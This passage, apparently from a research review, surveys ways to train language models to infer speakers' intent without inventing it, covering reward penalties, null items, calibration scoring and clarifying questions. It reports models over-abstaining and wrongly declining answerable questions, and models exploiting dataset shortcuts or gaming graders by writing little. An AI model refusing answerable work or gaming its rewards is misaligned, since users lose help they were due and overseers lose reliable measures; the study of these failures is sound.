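| Hu and colleagues | 81.7% | 84.6% | 85.8% | 86.4% |
| Ruis and colleagues | 82.7% | 84.3% | 86.5% | 86.2% |
| MetoQA | 71.8% | 76.2% | 80.3% | 80.0% |

The average gain was 5.50 points. It was 5.37 for the smaller Qwen3-8B, 5.28 for Gemma-4-E4B and 6.72 for GPT-OSS-20B, so the method does not depend on one family of models. Scores on tests of general knowledge and mathematics hardly changed.

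The control model gained 3.0 points, more than half as much, so practice on self-written items accounts for much of the improvement. The contrast with alternatives added about 2.5 points. On the test by Hu and colleagues, the two methods differ by only 1.2 points, which is two answers on a test that the scores imply had 169 questions. The advantage is more convincing because it appeared on all three tests.

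Park and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B on explanations, using the method of Sravanthi and colleagues. The model's accuracy rose from 80.3% to 82.8% on the test by Ruis and colleagues, which overlaps with the training data, but fell from 73.4% to 69.8% on the test by Hu and colleagues. Unlike the small models in the original study, Qwen3-8B already reasons before it answers, so it may have had less to learn from another model's explanations.

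### Fewer missed intents, but no fewer unsupported inferences

To see what kinds of mistakes remain at near-human accuracy, Park and colleagues sorted the models' wrong answers on the test by Hu and colleagues into five types. Errors in which the model missed the speaker's purpose fell from 40 to 22, overly literal readings from 30 to 15, and failures with figurative language or humour from 8 to 4.

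Two types of error did not decrease. One was misjudging how events in a story connect. The other was unsupported inference, in which a model reads too much into weak cues or makes assumptions the text does not justify. Since the total number of errors fell, unsupported inferences made up a larger share of those that remained.

This happened even though the instructions in step 3 told the model not to infer more than the context and the speaker's wording supported. Arai and Ren had similarly found that warnings against over-reading made little or no difference to larger models. Park and colleagues suggest that a model can think of a plausible alternative remark without checking whether the situation supports the comparison. In RSA terms, the model would be reasoning correctly from alternatives the speaker never considered, and more practice at the reasoning would not fix that.

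The labels are somewhat uncertain. GPT-4.1-mini both proposed the five types and assigned them, and it could give one wrong answer several labels. Three people labelled 40 of the errors without knowing which model had made them. They agreed with each other on 83.8% of the decisions and with GPT-4.1-mini on 82.6%. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.63 among the people and 0.61 between them and GPT-4.1-mini. GPT-4.1-mini therefore agreed with the people about as well as they agreed with each other, but they often disagreed about why an answer was wrong.

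A few changed labels would not undo a fall from 40 to 22, but they could easily hide a small change in unsupported inference. The unsupported inference category is also broader than invented intent, because it includes cases where a model picks a wrong answer for some other reason and then makes up a justification.

The choice of test matters more than the labels because the tasks about a speaker's meaning contain no null items and few tempting over-readings, so a model has little chance to invent intent. The error count is good evidence that this training reduces missed intent, and some evidence that it does not reduce invented intent. But it cannot show whether a trained model has become more likely to see criticism in context B, where Dana asked only about the slides.

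Park and colleagues also tried the method on speakers who are not simply being helpful. They compared model and human judgements of which answers in courtroom cross-examinations hurt the witness's own side. After training, Qwen3-14B's correlation with the human judgements rose from 0.047 to 0.062, a much smaller change than the variation between runs. The trained model identified some concessions that the original had missed. For example, one witness answered "Yes" when asked to confirm that the defendant had talked voluntarily and without a lawyer. The original model treated the clear answer as good for the witness's side, while the trained model identified it as what the questioner wanted. But both correlations are close to zero, so training on cooperative speakers seems to have taught the model little about speakers with something to protect.

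### Penalizing literal answers

A more direct way to make a model less literal is to deduct reward when its answer resembles the literal content. *Beyond the Literal* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) did this with internet memes. One example pairs a cheerful cartoon dog with the caption "another great Monday." The person who posted it is complaining about work, but models often just describe the dog.

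Their model first writes a literal description, then reasons about why someone would post the meme, and finally states the intent. The part of the reward that scores the stated intent is:

reward = (similarity of the final answer to a reference intent) − λ × (similarity of the final answer to the model's own literal description)

A separate program scores how similar two texts are in meaning, from −1 to 1. λ (lambda) sets the size of the penalty. The model also earns a full point for using the right format, and a much smaller reward for recognizing whether the feeling someone shows matches the real one.

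On a benchmark of Reddit memes, Qwen3-VL-8B scored 16.0 before training, 29.5 after training without the penalty and 32.8 after training with it. The score, ROUGE-L, measures how closely an answer's wording follows a reference answer. The best values of λ were between 0.3 and 0.7. With larger penalties, the answers moved still further from the literal description but matched the reference intents less well. Zhao and colleagues call the model at this point "contrarian rather than pragmatic," and note that what people mean sometimes overlaps with what they literally show.

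A sincere post might show a photo of a puppy with the caption "I love her so much." The plain answer, that the owner loves the puppy, might have a similarity of 0.9 to both the reference intent and the literal description. An invented answer, that the owner is hiding loneliness, might have similarities of 0.6 and 0.4. If the penalty's weight, λ, is 0.3, the plain answer gets a reward of 0.63 and the invented one gets 0.48. If λ is 1, the plain answer gets 0 and the invented one gets 0.2. With these made-up numbers, the invented answer gets the higher reward whenever λ is above 0.6. The penalty applies whether or not a post has a hidden meaning, so it reduces the reward for a correct answer most when the literal reading is right.

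Zhao and colleagues divided their test posts into three groups by how far the intended meaning departed from the literal content. Adding the penalty raised Qwen3-VL-8B's score by 7.8 points in the group with the largest gap and by 1.6 in the group with the smallest. For InternVL3-8B, the changes were +6.2 and −0.2. A moderate penalty therefore helped where models had been missing the intent and did no obvious harm elsewhere. However, the score is based on wording, so one invented detail in a long answer would barely affect it.

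They also say that their model does not over-interpret posts whose meaning is nearly literal, but support this with only two selected examples. In one, a post titled "checking my inbox first thing in the morning" shows a calm man who turns into a ghoul after looking at his screen. The trained model explained that the person dreads opening work emails on Monday morning. The post doesn't mention work, but that is a reasonable guess, and the reference answer also assumes it. The post doesn't mention Monday either, and the model made up that detail.

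The training data may encourage guesses of this kind. To produce the reference intents, Zhao and colleagues had the model interpret each post after reading the most popular comments on it. Those comments show how readers understood the post, which can differ from what its author meant, as Oprea and Magdy found with sarcasm. The model then has to reach the same interpretation without the comments, sometimes from a post that does not contain enough evidence for it. *SarcasmReasoner* (2026) recommends training models to ground their explanations of sarcasm in evidence, such as a speaker's facial expression or tone of voice.

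### Shortcuts in theory-of-mind training

Theory of mind, also called mentalizing, means inferring what other people think and want. Researchers often test it with stories about moved objects. Suppose Dana leaves a laptop in the kitchen and goes out, and Lee moves it to the office. A first-order question asks where Dana thinks the laptop is. A second-order question asks where Lee thinks Dana will look for it, and higher-order questions add more people. These questions have definite answers, so a program can compute the reward without a model as judge.

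Sarangi and Salam (2025), in *Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind*, used reinforcement learning to train seven versions of Qwen2.5-7B, one on each possible combination of three theory-of-mind datasets. Accuracy rose sharply on the datasets a model had trained on. On FANToM, which uses conversations that people join and leave, it rose from 27% to over 90%. On OpenToM, which none of the models had trained on, the seven scored between 56.9% and 61.8%, compared with 59.2% for the original model when it reasoned step by step.

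The models did not transfer what they had learned even to a new kind of question about the same conversations. The model trained only on FANToM's two-choice questions about beliefs scored 40.9% when it had to list everyone who knew a fact, compared with 43.0% for the original model.

Results on Hi-ToM, which goes up to fourth-order questions, suggest why. Before training, the model did worse on higher-order questions, with 65.8% correct on the first order and 34.2% on the fourth. After training on the first three orders, it scored 73.3% on the first and 94.2% on the untrained fourth. A model that was keeping track of people's beliefs would be unlikely to do better with four people than with one. Sarangi and Salam concluded that it had learned to exploit a pattern in the computer-generated stories.

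Zhong, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *From Shortcuts to Reasoning*, found such a pattern in Hi-ToM, where the answer is usually where the object was when the first person named in the question left the scene. Using this rule alone, a model can answer 95% of all questions and 99% of third- and fourth-order questions correctly, without reasoning about what the other people think.

To look for similar rules elsewhere, they showed a language model some solved questions from each dataset and asked it to suggest shortcuts. They turned each suggestion into a short program and ran it on other questions. A rule counted as a shortcut if it beat guessing, or always giving the most common answer, by at least 20 percentage points. They also checked whether superficial features such as option length predicted the right answer. Four of the eight datasets had shortcuts, including all three that Sarangi and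 Salam had trained on.

Some of FANToM's two-choice questions about facts include an option saying that the text "does not provide" the information, and that option is never correct. A model trained on these questions can learn the shortcut of always rejecting it. This rewards unsupported answers, but an assistant should sometimes say that a remark leaves a person's intent unclear.

Training on data with shortcuts also lowered models' accuracy on other tests. After training on ExploreToM, a 7B model's accuracy on that dataset rose from 62% to about 95%, but its accuracy on Hi-ToM fell from 43.6% to about 35%. This happened with both supervised training and reinforcement learning, so the data probably caused the drop.

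### Better results without the shortcuts

Zhong and colleagues then trained models on the four datasets in which they had found no shortcuts. They compared supervised training on the correct answers with reinforcement learning in which the model reasons before it answers. The table shows accuracy for 7B models, with the two datasets that use video averaged.

| Test | Before training | Supervised training | Reinforcement learning |
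|---|---|---|---|
| OpenToM (stories) | 46.4% | 83.1% | 89.1% |
| ToMATO (conversations) | 67.5% | 87.9% | 90.0% |
| MMToM and MuMA-ToM (video and text) | 44.2% | 74.8% | 82.2% |

Without the reasoning, reinforcement learning reached only 78.7% on OpenToM, less than supervised training. The researchers also changed a crucial word in each story, such as "like" to "dislike," so that the right answer changed too. Accuracy on OpenToM then fell by 7.9 points for the models that reasoned, compared with 17.1 after supervised training. A model that responds to such a change is using the evidence in the story, which it must also do to tell context A from context B.

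These results are compatible with the failure that Sarangi and Salam reported, since both teams used versions of the same 7B model but trained it on different data. The evidence for transfer is modest. After reinforcement learning on OpenToM alone, accuracy on ToMATO rose from 67.5% to 70.4%, whereas supervised training lowered it to 56.8%. Accuracy on ExploreToM rose by 9 points, but this gain is weaker evidence of reasoning because simple rules work well on that dataset. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that their four datasets may contain shortcuts they did not find.

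Accuracy on these tests does not separate missed intent from invented intent. Zhong and colleagues came closest to measuring invention by having GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro rate the models' reasoning for faithfulness, which included not making up events the story did not support. After reinforcement learning, the average rating rose from 2.2 to 9.4 out of 10 on OpenToM and from 4.1 to 9.5 on ToMATO. This is the most encouraging evidence that training can reduce invention, although it concerns events in a story more than the motives behind them. A model can also easily get a high rating by writing very little. The model trained on ExploreToM's shortcuts scored 9.8 for faithfulness but only 1.0 for logical consistency, because it jumped to an answer without giving reasons that could contain an invention.

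## Rewards that make guessing costly

The training methods that reduced missed intent did little to discourage models from inventing intent. A developer can change both the reward and the training items, and can use a short calculation to find how large the penalty for a wrong guess must be.

### When an attribution pays

Suppose a grader gives 1 point for a right attribution, deducts *c* points for a wrong one, and gives 0 if the model attributes nothing. If the attribution has a probability *p* of being right, its expected score is:

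p − c × (1 − p)

The model gains by attributing only when this is above zero, which happens when:

p > c / (1 + c)

The hits-only reward sets *c* to 0, which makes the threshold 0, so every guess with any chance of being right is worth making. The threshold rises to 0.5 if *c* is 1, 0.75 if *c* is 3, and 0.9 if *c* is 9.

In context A, where Dana asked about the whole talk, the RSA example gave a probability of 0.75 that Lee has reservations. With *c* at 1, attributing reservations to Lee earns 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5 points on average. With *c* at 3, it earns 0, the same as attributing nothing. The probability that Lee is jealous was about 0.14, so attributing jealousy earns 0.14 points on average under the hits-only reward but loses 0.72 with *c* at 1.

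The penalty can depend on the kind of claim. A false accusation of jealousy does more harm than a false report of reservations, so a developer might set *c* at 9 for motives and 1 for implicatures. In the earlier example, three independent incidents raised the probability of jealousy to 59%, which would justify the accusation if *c* were 1 but not if it were 9.

Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence threshold *t* in the question itself, with an instruction to answer only if the model is more than *t* confident, because a mistake loses t/(1 − t) points. This is the same formula solved for the penalty. At a threshold of 0.75 the penalty is 3, although the paper prints 2, which corresponds to a threshold of two-thirds. They point out that no single model can be best for every user without a stated threshold, because some users want more guesses than others.

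### Credit for leaving a remark alone

Unlike "I don't know," "Lee meant nothing more" is a claim that can be right or wrong, so a grader can score it. Let *r* be the reward for correctly attributing nothing and *m* the penalty for a miss. With a single candidate reading that has a probability *p* of being right, the expected scores are:

- **attributing it:** p − c × (1 − p)
- **attributing nothing:** r × (1 − p) − m × p

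Attributing is the better choice when:

p > (c + r) / (1 + m + c + r)

If the speaker meant only what they said, a model that invents a further meaning scores c + r points less than one that doesn't. If the speaker did mean something more, a model that misses it scores 1 + m points less than one that finds it. The threshold depends only on the ratio of these two differences.

The table applies the formula to Lee's reply. In context B, where Dana asked only whether the slides were readable, the assumed probability that Lee is hinting at criticism is 0.1.

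| c | r | m | Threshold | Best choice in context A (0.75) | Best choice in context B (0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Attribute | Attribute |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.50 | Attribute | Leave alone |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.67 | Attribute | Leave alone |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 0.80 | Leave alone | Leave alone |
| 3 | 1 | 3 | 0.50 | Attribute | Leave alone |

A penalty for missing intent can cancel out a penalty for inventing it. In the last row, a wrong attribution loses 3 points, yet the threshold is no higher than under ordinary right-or-wrong marking (second row).

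Suppose a model can also answer that the remark leaves the matter open, and that this answer always earns 0. "Lee meant nothing more" then scores better on average only when *p* is below r/(r + m). With *c* at 2, *r* at 1 and *m* at 2, the model does best to attribute reservations when *p* is above 0.67, deny them when it is below 0.33, and call the reply unclear in between. It would attribute reservations in context A and deny a hint in context B. The possibility that Lee arrived late lowered the probability to 0.6 in the equivalent example with letters, and at that probability the model would do best to say that it can't tell. If *m* is 0, denying a hidden meaning never loses points, so the model has no reason to admit uncertainty.

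The grader should award *r* only once per remark. Otherwise a model could collect points by listing things Lee probably isn't, such as jealous, bored, or in debt.

### Null items in training

Penalties for invention have little effect if the training set offers few opportunities to invent. In the benchmark example, the eager reader always attributes a hidden meaning and gets 90 of 100 hints right. The careful reader gets 85 of the hints right, along with 90 of 100 plain remarks. The table shows their total points under four rewards, all with *m* at 0, assuming that each reader names a wrong meaning for 10 hints and the careful reader takes the other 5 literally.

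| Reward | 100 hints: always attribute | 100 hints: careful | 100 hints and 100 plain remarks: always attribute | 100 hints and 100 plain remarks: careful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hits only | 90 | 85 | 90 | 85 |
| Penalty for wrong attributions (c = 1) | 80 | 75 | −20 | 65 |
| Credit for "nothing more" (r = 1) | 90 | 85 | 90 | 175 |
| Both | 80 | 75 | −20 | 155 |

A careful model outscores one that always attributes unstated intent only if the training set includes plain remarks (null items) and the reward depends on how the model handles them. Even with null items in the set, the model that always attributes intent scores higher if the reward counts only hits.

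Experiments on mathematics show how much null items can matter. In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) used o3-mini to make competition problems unanswerable, for example by deleting a necessary condition. They then trained four models with reinforcement learning. The reward was 1 for solving a solvable problem or saying "I don't know" to an unanswerable one, and 0 otherwise.

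After training on solvable problems alone, Qwen2.5-7B declined to answer 1% of the unanswerable test problems. When unanswerable problems made up a tenth of the training set, it declined 73%. Accuracy on solvable problems fell by at most 2 percentage points on four tests and by 8 on the fifth, which has only 40 problems. The right proportion varied between models. A smaller model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, learned almost nothing from a 10% share and needed 30%. At 50%, Llama-3.1-8B's average accuracy on solvable problems was 25%, compared with 36% without unanswerable problems in training.

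Qwen2.5-7B also declined 94% of a set of unanswerable factual questions, up from 1%, although it was trained only on mathematics. Shi and colleagues interpret this as the model learning to recognize the limits of its knowledge. But the answerable questions in their tests were all mathematical, so the model may have become more likely to decline any factual question, answerable or not.

In *Abstain-R1* (Liang, Zhai and Kang, 2026), null items made a 3-billion-parameter model more careful but less helpful on questions it could have answered. About 30% of its reinforcement-learning examples were unanswerable. The trained model declined 68.1% of unanswerable test questions, while a version trained without such examples declined 4.4%. It also wrongly declined 20.4% of answerable questions and answered 57.2% of them correctly, while the other version declined 0.5% and answered 67.5% correctly.

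### Scoring stated confidence

A threshold reduces every belief to a yes or a no. At a threshold of 0.5, a model that assigns a 55% probability to Lee having reservations gets the same reward for the same sentence as one that assigns 95%. A grader that also scores stated confidence can reward "Lee probably has reservations" when "probably" is the right level of confidence.

The grader needs a scoring rule, a formula that compares the model's stated confidence in a claim with whether the claim is right. A rule is proper if, on average, a model can do no better than state its real probability. A penalty equal to the distance between the confidence and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the claim is right and 0 if it is wrong, may look reasonable but is not proper. For a claim with a 0.75 chance of being right, stating 75% gives an average penalty of 0.75 × 0.25 + 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.375. Stating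 100% gives an average penalty of only 0.25, so this rule rewards exaggerated confidence.

The Brier score fixes this by squaring the distance:

penalty = (stated confidence − outcome)²

For the same claim:

- **stating 75%** costs 0.75 × 0.25² + 0.25 × 0.75² = 0.1875;
- **stating 90%** costs 0.75 × 0.1² + 0.25 × 0.9² = 0.21;
- **stating 100%** costs 0.25 × 1² = 0.25;
- **stating 50%** also costs 0.25.

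The Brier score alone has a loophole. A model can give an answer that is certainly wrong, state 0% confidence and pay no penalty. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, therefore added a point for being right:

reward = (1 if right, 0 if wrong) − (stated confidence − outcome)²

They proved that the best strategy under this reward is to give the answer most likely to be right and to state its true probability. An answer with probability *p* of being right earns p² on average when the model states *p* accurately, so answers more likely to be right still earn more.

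| Answer about Lee in context A | Expected reward |
|---|---|
| Lee has reservations, 75% confident | 0.56 |
| Lee has reservations, 100% confident | 0.50 |
| Lee is jealous, 14% confident | 0.02 |
| Lee is jealous, 90% confident | −0.56 |

The proof doesn't cover every proper scoring rule. Under the logarithmic score, for example, an answer with a 50% chance of being right, and honestly reported as such, would score 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average. That is less than the 0 points for a wrong answer given 0% confidence.

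Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with this reward on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed some of the necessary paragraphs, so the model often had incomplete evidence. To measure calibration error, they grouped answers by stated confidence and averaged the gap between that confidence and the share of answers that were right. The error was 0.37 after ordinary right-or-wrong training and 0.03 with the new reward. Accuracy was nearly the same, at 63.0% and 62.1%.

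Asking the ordinarily trained model to think about its uncertainty before stating its confidence reduced the error only to 0.34, so the improvement came mainly from the reward. On six datasets that the model hadn't trained on, the error fell from 0.46 after ordinary training to 0.21, which is still a typical gap of about 21 percentage points between confidence and accuracy. *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty* (2026) describes a successor, also for factual questions, that replaces the Brier score with a reward based on entropy, a measure of uncertainty.

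### Why a larger penalty may change nothing

Other researchers train models to decide for themselves whether to answer. A common scheme gives 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. *TIAR* (2026) notes that this fixes the threshold at 0.5, meaning that answering has the higher expected score only when the model is more likely to be right than wrong. *TIAR* proposes a higher reward for abstaining on hard questions and a lower one on easy questions. By the same arithmetic, its formula leaves the threshold at 0.5 but doubles the difference in expected score between answering and abstaining.

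In practice, models often don't respond to the size of the penalty. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) attributes this to dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, the last step of the reward adjustment that Park and colleagues also used.

Suppose four of eight answers are wrong and the other four are "I don't know." If a wrong answer loses 1 point, the average is −0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.5, so the adjusted scores are −1 for the wrong answers and +1 for abstaining. If a wrong answer loses 9 points, the average is −4.5 and the standard deviation is 4.5, so the adjusted scores are the same and the larger penalty has no effect. This happens in every group that contains only two different rewards, and groups with three were rare.

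The same step can also exaggerate a small difference between rewards. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) reports an experiment that gave models 1 point for right answers, −1 for wrong ones, and various rewards for abstaining. Raising the reward for abstaining from −1 to −0.9 should move the threshold only from 0 to 0.05. Instead, the share of questions the models answered dropped abruptly, and raising the reward further made little difference. Dividing by the standard deviation would explain this, because it stretches a gap of 0.1 between two rewards to the same size as a gap of 1.

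He and colleagues removed the division and scaled down all the rewards for high thresholds as training progressed, so that huge penalties wouldn't dominate. Scaling every reward for a given threshold by the same factor doesn't change which choice is best. They put the threshold in the prompt and trained a single model, Qwen3-4B, to follow it. On average across eight tests of mathematics, science and factual knowledge, the model abstained on about 19% of questions at a threshold of 0.1 and 49% at 0.9. Its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%. The model responded to the threshold, but its accuracy at 0.9 was still well short of 90%.

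A developer who adds a penalty for invented intent therefore needs to check that the training procedure preserves the penalty. Otherwise, even a correctly designed penalty could have no effect on the model.

### From facts to intentions

All these training results concern questions with a known answer. Kalai and colleagues leave misread intent out of their definition of an error. Their example is a user who asks about phones, meaning landlines, and gets an answer about mobile phones. Nobody can identify that mistake from the question and answer alone. Liang and colleagues likewise exclude questions where the user's meaning is unclear.

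The formulas apply equally well to intentions, since they require only a claim, a probability and a grader that can determine whether the claim was right. It is unclear whether the training would work as well. The calibration that Damani and colleagues achieved on HotpotQA weakened on other factual questions, so there is little reason to expect it to carry over intact to remarks like Lee's. A developer would probably need to train on examples about intent, which are hard to grade.

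The evidence on intentions comes from tests of models without such training. It suggests that a model can register uncertainty about what someone means without acting on that uncertainty.

### Asking instead of guessing

An assistant can often ask the person what they mean. Suppose a question costs *k* points and the answer settles the matter, so that asking earns 1 − k. With a penalty of *c* for a wrong guess, asking beats guessing when:

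p < 1 − k / (1 + c)

Asking is worthwhile more often when the question is little trouble or a mistake would be serious. Kalai and colleagues note that right-or-wrong grading gives no credit for a request for clarification, so a model graded this way gains nothing by asking.

Bila and colleagues tested this choice in a game called Build What I Mean. A model places coloured blocks on a grid by following instructions from two speakers, Pia and Lisa. Each gives 20 instructions, 12 of which leave out a colour or a number. Pia might ask for a red stack of three blocks and then "a yellow stack directly to the right of the red one." The natural inference is that the yellow stack also has three blocks. This kind of inference is always right for Pia, but it is right for only 4 of Lisa's 12 incomplete instructions. After each attempt, the model sees the structure the speaker had in mind, so it can learn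 whom to trust.

A correct structure earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 10. The model may ask one question per instruction, which deducts 5 points, and the answer is always accurate. Asking and then building correctly therefore earns 5 points. Guessing earns 10*p* − 10(1 − *p*) points on average, where *p* is the probability that the guess is correct, so it beats asking only if *p* is above 0.75. A builder who knew both speakers would never question Pia and would earn 10 points for each of her incomplete instructions. With Lisa, guessing loses 3.3 points on average, so the builder should ask every time.

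The table gives the average number of questions for each speaker. The scores are estimates from the reported averages, and the last row is for a hypothetical perfect builder who knows both speakers from the start.

| Builder | Questions to Pia | Questions to Lisa | Structures right | Estimated score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.25 | 0 | 73.1% | 184 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 11.75 | 12 | 85.6% | 166 |
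| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8.5 | 9.5 | 89.4% | 225 |
| Perfect builder | 0 | 12 | 100% | 340 |

GPT-5.1 almost never asked questions, even when guessing was a losing strategy. Gemini asked about nearly every incomplete instruction, whoever gave it. It built more structures correctly than GPT-5.1, but the penalty for its questions outweighed the gain. Gemini still got 14% of the structures wrong despite asking so often, so guessing can't explain all of its errors.

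In a separate experiment, the models couldn't ask questions but rated their confidence from 1 to 4 after each structure. On incomplete instructions, average ratings were lower for Lisa than for Pia by 0.6 points for GPT-5.1, 0.28 for Gemini and 0.1 for Claude. GPT-5.1's ratings showed the clearest sign of distrusting Lisa, yet it asked her no questions when it was able to. All three models said afterwards that Pia was easier to follow, but they wrongly attributed this to Lisa leaving out information more often.

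People did distinguish between the speakers. The 40 participants who asked at least one question asked on 37.1% of trials with Lisa and 27.5% with Pia, even though nobody answered their questions. The comparison with the models is loose, since people lost no points for asking. In a pilot where the models lost no points for asking either, they asked about almost every incomplete instruction.

### Training models to ask

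Training that rewards any question would teach a model to ask constantly, as Gemini did. Liang and colleagues rewarded the model for identifying what was missing. On an unanswerable question, their model earned 0.3 points for saying "I don't know" and another 0.7 if it correctly named the missing information. A second model judged the explanation by comparing it with a reference. For example, one problem requires finding x² + y but never defines *y*. Pointing this out earns the full point, while asking about some other detail earns only 0.3.

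The trained model declined to answer and correctly identified the gap on 55.1% of unanswerable questions, compared with 0.6% before training. Without the extra reward for identifying the gap, the rate was still 50.2%. Most of the skill came from an earlier stage, in which the model learned from examples written by a larger model. Without that stage, the rate was 8.5%.

This only trains the model to notice what to ask, because the exchange ends before anyone replies. A similar reward could still work for intent. If Dana shows an assistant Lee's reply without any context, the most useful response is "What had you asked Lee?", because the answer would distinguish context A from context B. "How long have you known Lee?" would deserve much less credit.

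Asking a question is worthwhile only if the reply is informative. Dana can tell the assistant what the conversation was about, but not what Lee was thinking. Replies can also mislead, as Sikes and Sreedharan found when models invented more goals after asking questions. If the reply in the block game were right only 90% of the time, asking would earn 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 10 − 5 = 3 points instead of 5. Guessing would then earn more than asking whenever the guess had more than a 0.65 probability of being right.

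### Do heavy penalties bring back literal answers?

A developer who fears false accusations might set *c* at 9 for every attribution. The model would then have to be 90% sure before mentioning Lee's reservations. At 75% it would stay silent, even though most students in Holtgraves and Robinson's experiment accepted a similar reading. The model would be less than 90% sure about most everyday hints, so it would go back to answering literally.

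Training can make this worse than the formula predicts. In *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on easy and hard factual questions with a penalty for wrong answers. The mixture was hard enough that answering everything would lose points on average. On 500 easy questions that the model had not trained on, its typical probability of answering fell from 100% to below 1% within ten training steps. When forced to answer, it was still right at least 94% of the time.

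The hard questions had made the model less willing to answer any question, including the easy ones. A model that almost never answers almost never earns a point for being right, so training has little signal to correct the mistake. When the researchers removed the reward signal from the hard questions, the model kept answering the easy ones. A larger model, Qwen2.5-7B, also collapsed and recovered only after more than 6,000 steps. The experiments used a special format in which the model's first word committed it to answering or refusing, so the collapse may be less abrupt in ordinary conversation. But *KARL* (2026) also describes an "abstention trap" early in training with rewards of 1, 0 and −1.

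The average reward can make this failure look like progress, because it rises from a negative number towards zero as the model stops answering. A developer training a model to infer intent would need to track hits and false alarms separately during training, since a fall in both could mean the model has stopped making inferences.

Penalising a model for declining answerable questions helps to stop it from abstaining too often. Liang and colleagues deducted a point each time their model said "I don't know" to such a question. The model wrongly declined 20.4% of answerable questions with this deduction and 36.2% without it. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) describes a reward for abstaining that depends on how likely the model is to get each question right, with an adjustment to stop the model from collapsing into one behaviour.

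Che and colleagues instead recommend removing the option to abstain during training. The model always answers and reports its confidence. The grader scores both, giving more weight to correctness than to calibration, and the developer applies a confidence threshold only when people use the model. With this method, the share of questions on which the 1.5-billion-parameter model was confident enough to answer rose from 47% to about 80%, and accuracy rose from 43% to 69%. The researchers read the confidence from the model's internal activity, so they didn't show that the model could state it in words.

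This approach suits intent well because the right confidence threshold depends on the use. An assistant helping Dana reflect on the talk could mention a reading it was 60% confident in, while one drafting a complaint about Lee should require much higher confidence. Training would also have to include "nothing more" among the possible answers, because a model required to answer every time would otherwise have to find a hidden meaning.

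### Does calibration reproduce biased labels?

A proper scoring rule trains a model to predict the grader's verdicts, so if those verdicts are biased, a model perfectly calibrated to them will have the same bias. Suppose annotators see criticism in 60% of remarks like Lee's, but only 30% of the speakers meant any. A model gets the best Brier score by assigning a 60% probability to criticism, and a calibration test that uses the same annotators won't detect the error.

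The effect could be large. A model that perfectly predicted the onlookers' labels in Oprea and Magdy's sarcasm test would assign full confidence to every tweet they called sarcastic, but would be right about only 55% of them.

A lenient grader also distorts penalties. When *c* is 1, a model should attribute an intent only if the probability that it is correct is above 0.5. If the grader accepts one invented reading in five, that threshold falls to 0.375, because some wrong guesses now earn a point. Che and colleagues claim their guarantee only for grading by a program, and warn that it weakens if a language model acts as judge and gives credit for hedged wording.

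Averaging more opinions removes random disagreement but not a shared bias. For ImplicatureX, Spinoso-Di Piano and colleagues had five people rate the likelihood of each implied statement on a seven-point scale. Such ratings could teach a model that some implicatures are stronger than others, which a single "implied" label can't, but they still measure what readers believe. Even the two linguists who checked whether the implicatures were plausible had a Cohen's kappa of only 0.34. They agreed on 85% of the items, but both accepted most of them, so much of that agreement could have arisen by chance.

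The objection is therefore correct, but it applies to any reward that relies on those labels. Marking answers right or wrong would teach the model the same bias and also encourage it to answer with full confidence. If the model states a probability, a developer can at least correct it. For example, if the developer establishes what the speakers meant in a few hundred cases and finds that readings the model rates 60% likely are right 30% of the time, they can lower the model's confidence to match. In Build What I Mean, the researchers could check every inference because they had fixed the intended structure before the speaker gave the instruction.

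## How a grader can tell inference from invention

A penalty for wrong attributions works only if the grader can recognize them, which requires checking whether each attribution is supported as well as whether it is true. An attribution is supported when the words and context give good reason to accept it as confidently as the model states it. If a model reads "The slides were very clear" and concludes that Lee is jealous of Dana, the attribution is unsupported even if Lee really is jealous, because nothing in the exchange suggests it. A supported attribution can still turn out to be false.

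### Why checking the answer is not enough

A lucky guess and a sound inference can read exactly the same, which causes trouble in training:

1. In context A, where Dana asked about the whole talk, a careful model notices that Lee praised only the slides. A suspicious model finds criticism in almost every compliment. Both write, "Lee probably has reservations."
2. Suppose Lee did have reservations. A grader that only compares the answer with the truth gives both models the same score.
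3. Training strengthens whatever produced a high-scoring answer. In the suspicious model, that is the habit of finding criticism.
4. The same habit produces the same answer in context B, where Dana asked only whether the slides were readable and the criticism is invented.
5. A grader that checks only the answer therefore rewards invention whenever the invention happens to be right.

Null items reduce the problem because the suspicious model loses points on them. But they help only if the grader knows what each speaker meant, and for most real remarks nobody has recorded that. Without that record, the grader has to judge how well the evidence supports the model's reading.

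Mathematics has the same problem, even though its answers are easy to check. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) reports that models rewarded only for their final answers often reached correct ones through flawed reasoning. Also rewarding the reasoning narrowed the gap between how often a model's answer was right and how often its solution was sound.

### Knowing the person well

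One might object that people who know someone well are right to go beyond that person's words. A friend of twenty years might hear Lee's reply and know that Lee disliked the talk, without being able to explain how. Most people would trust that friend over a stranger with a well-argued interpretation, but a grader that requires support from the exchange would mark the friend down.

A friend of Lee's has more evidence of what he thinks than a stranger does. If Lee has always warmly praised arguments he liked, his silence about this one is stronger evidence that he didn't like it. A grader should count everything the model had access to, including earlier conversations, and ask the model to say what it relied on. The friend may be unable to say what they relied on, but a long record of being right about Lee is also evidence, and a grader could check it. An assistant reading one message from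 a stranger has no history with that person and no record of being right about them.

General knowledge about people supports much less. "Colleagues are often envious" applies to every colleague Dana has, whatever they said about the slides. It can justify a low probability that Lee is jealous, but not the claim that Lee is.

### Invented facts about users

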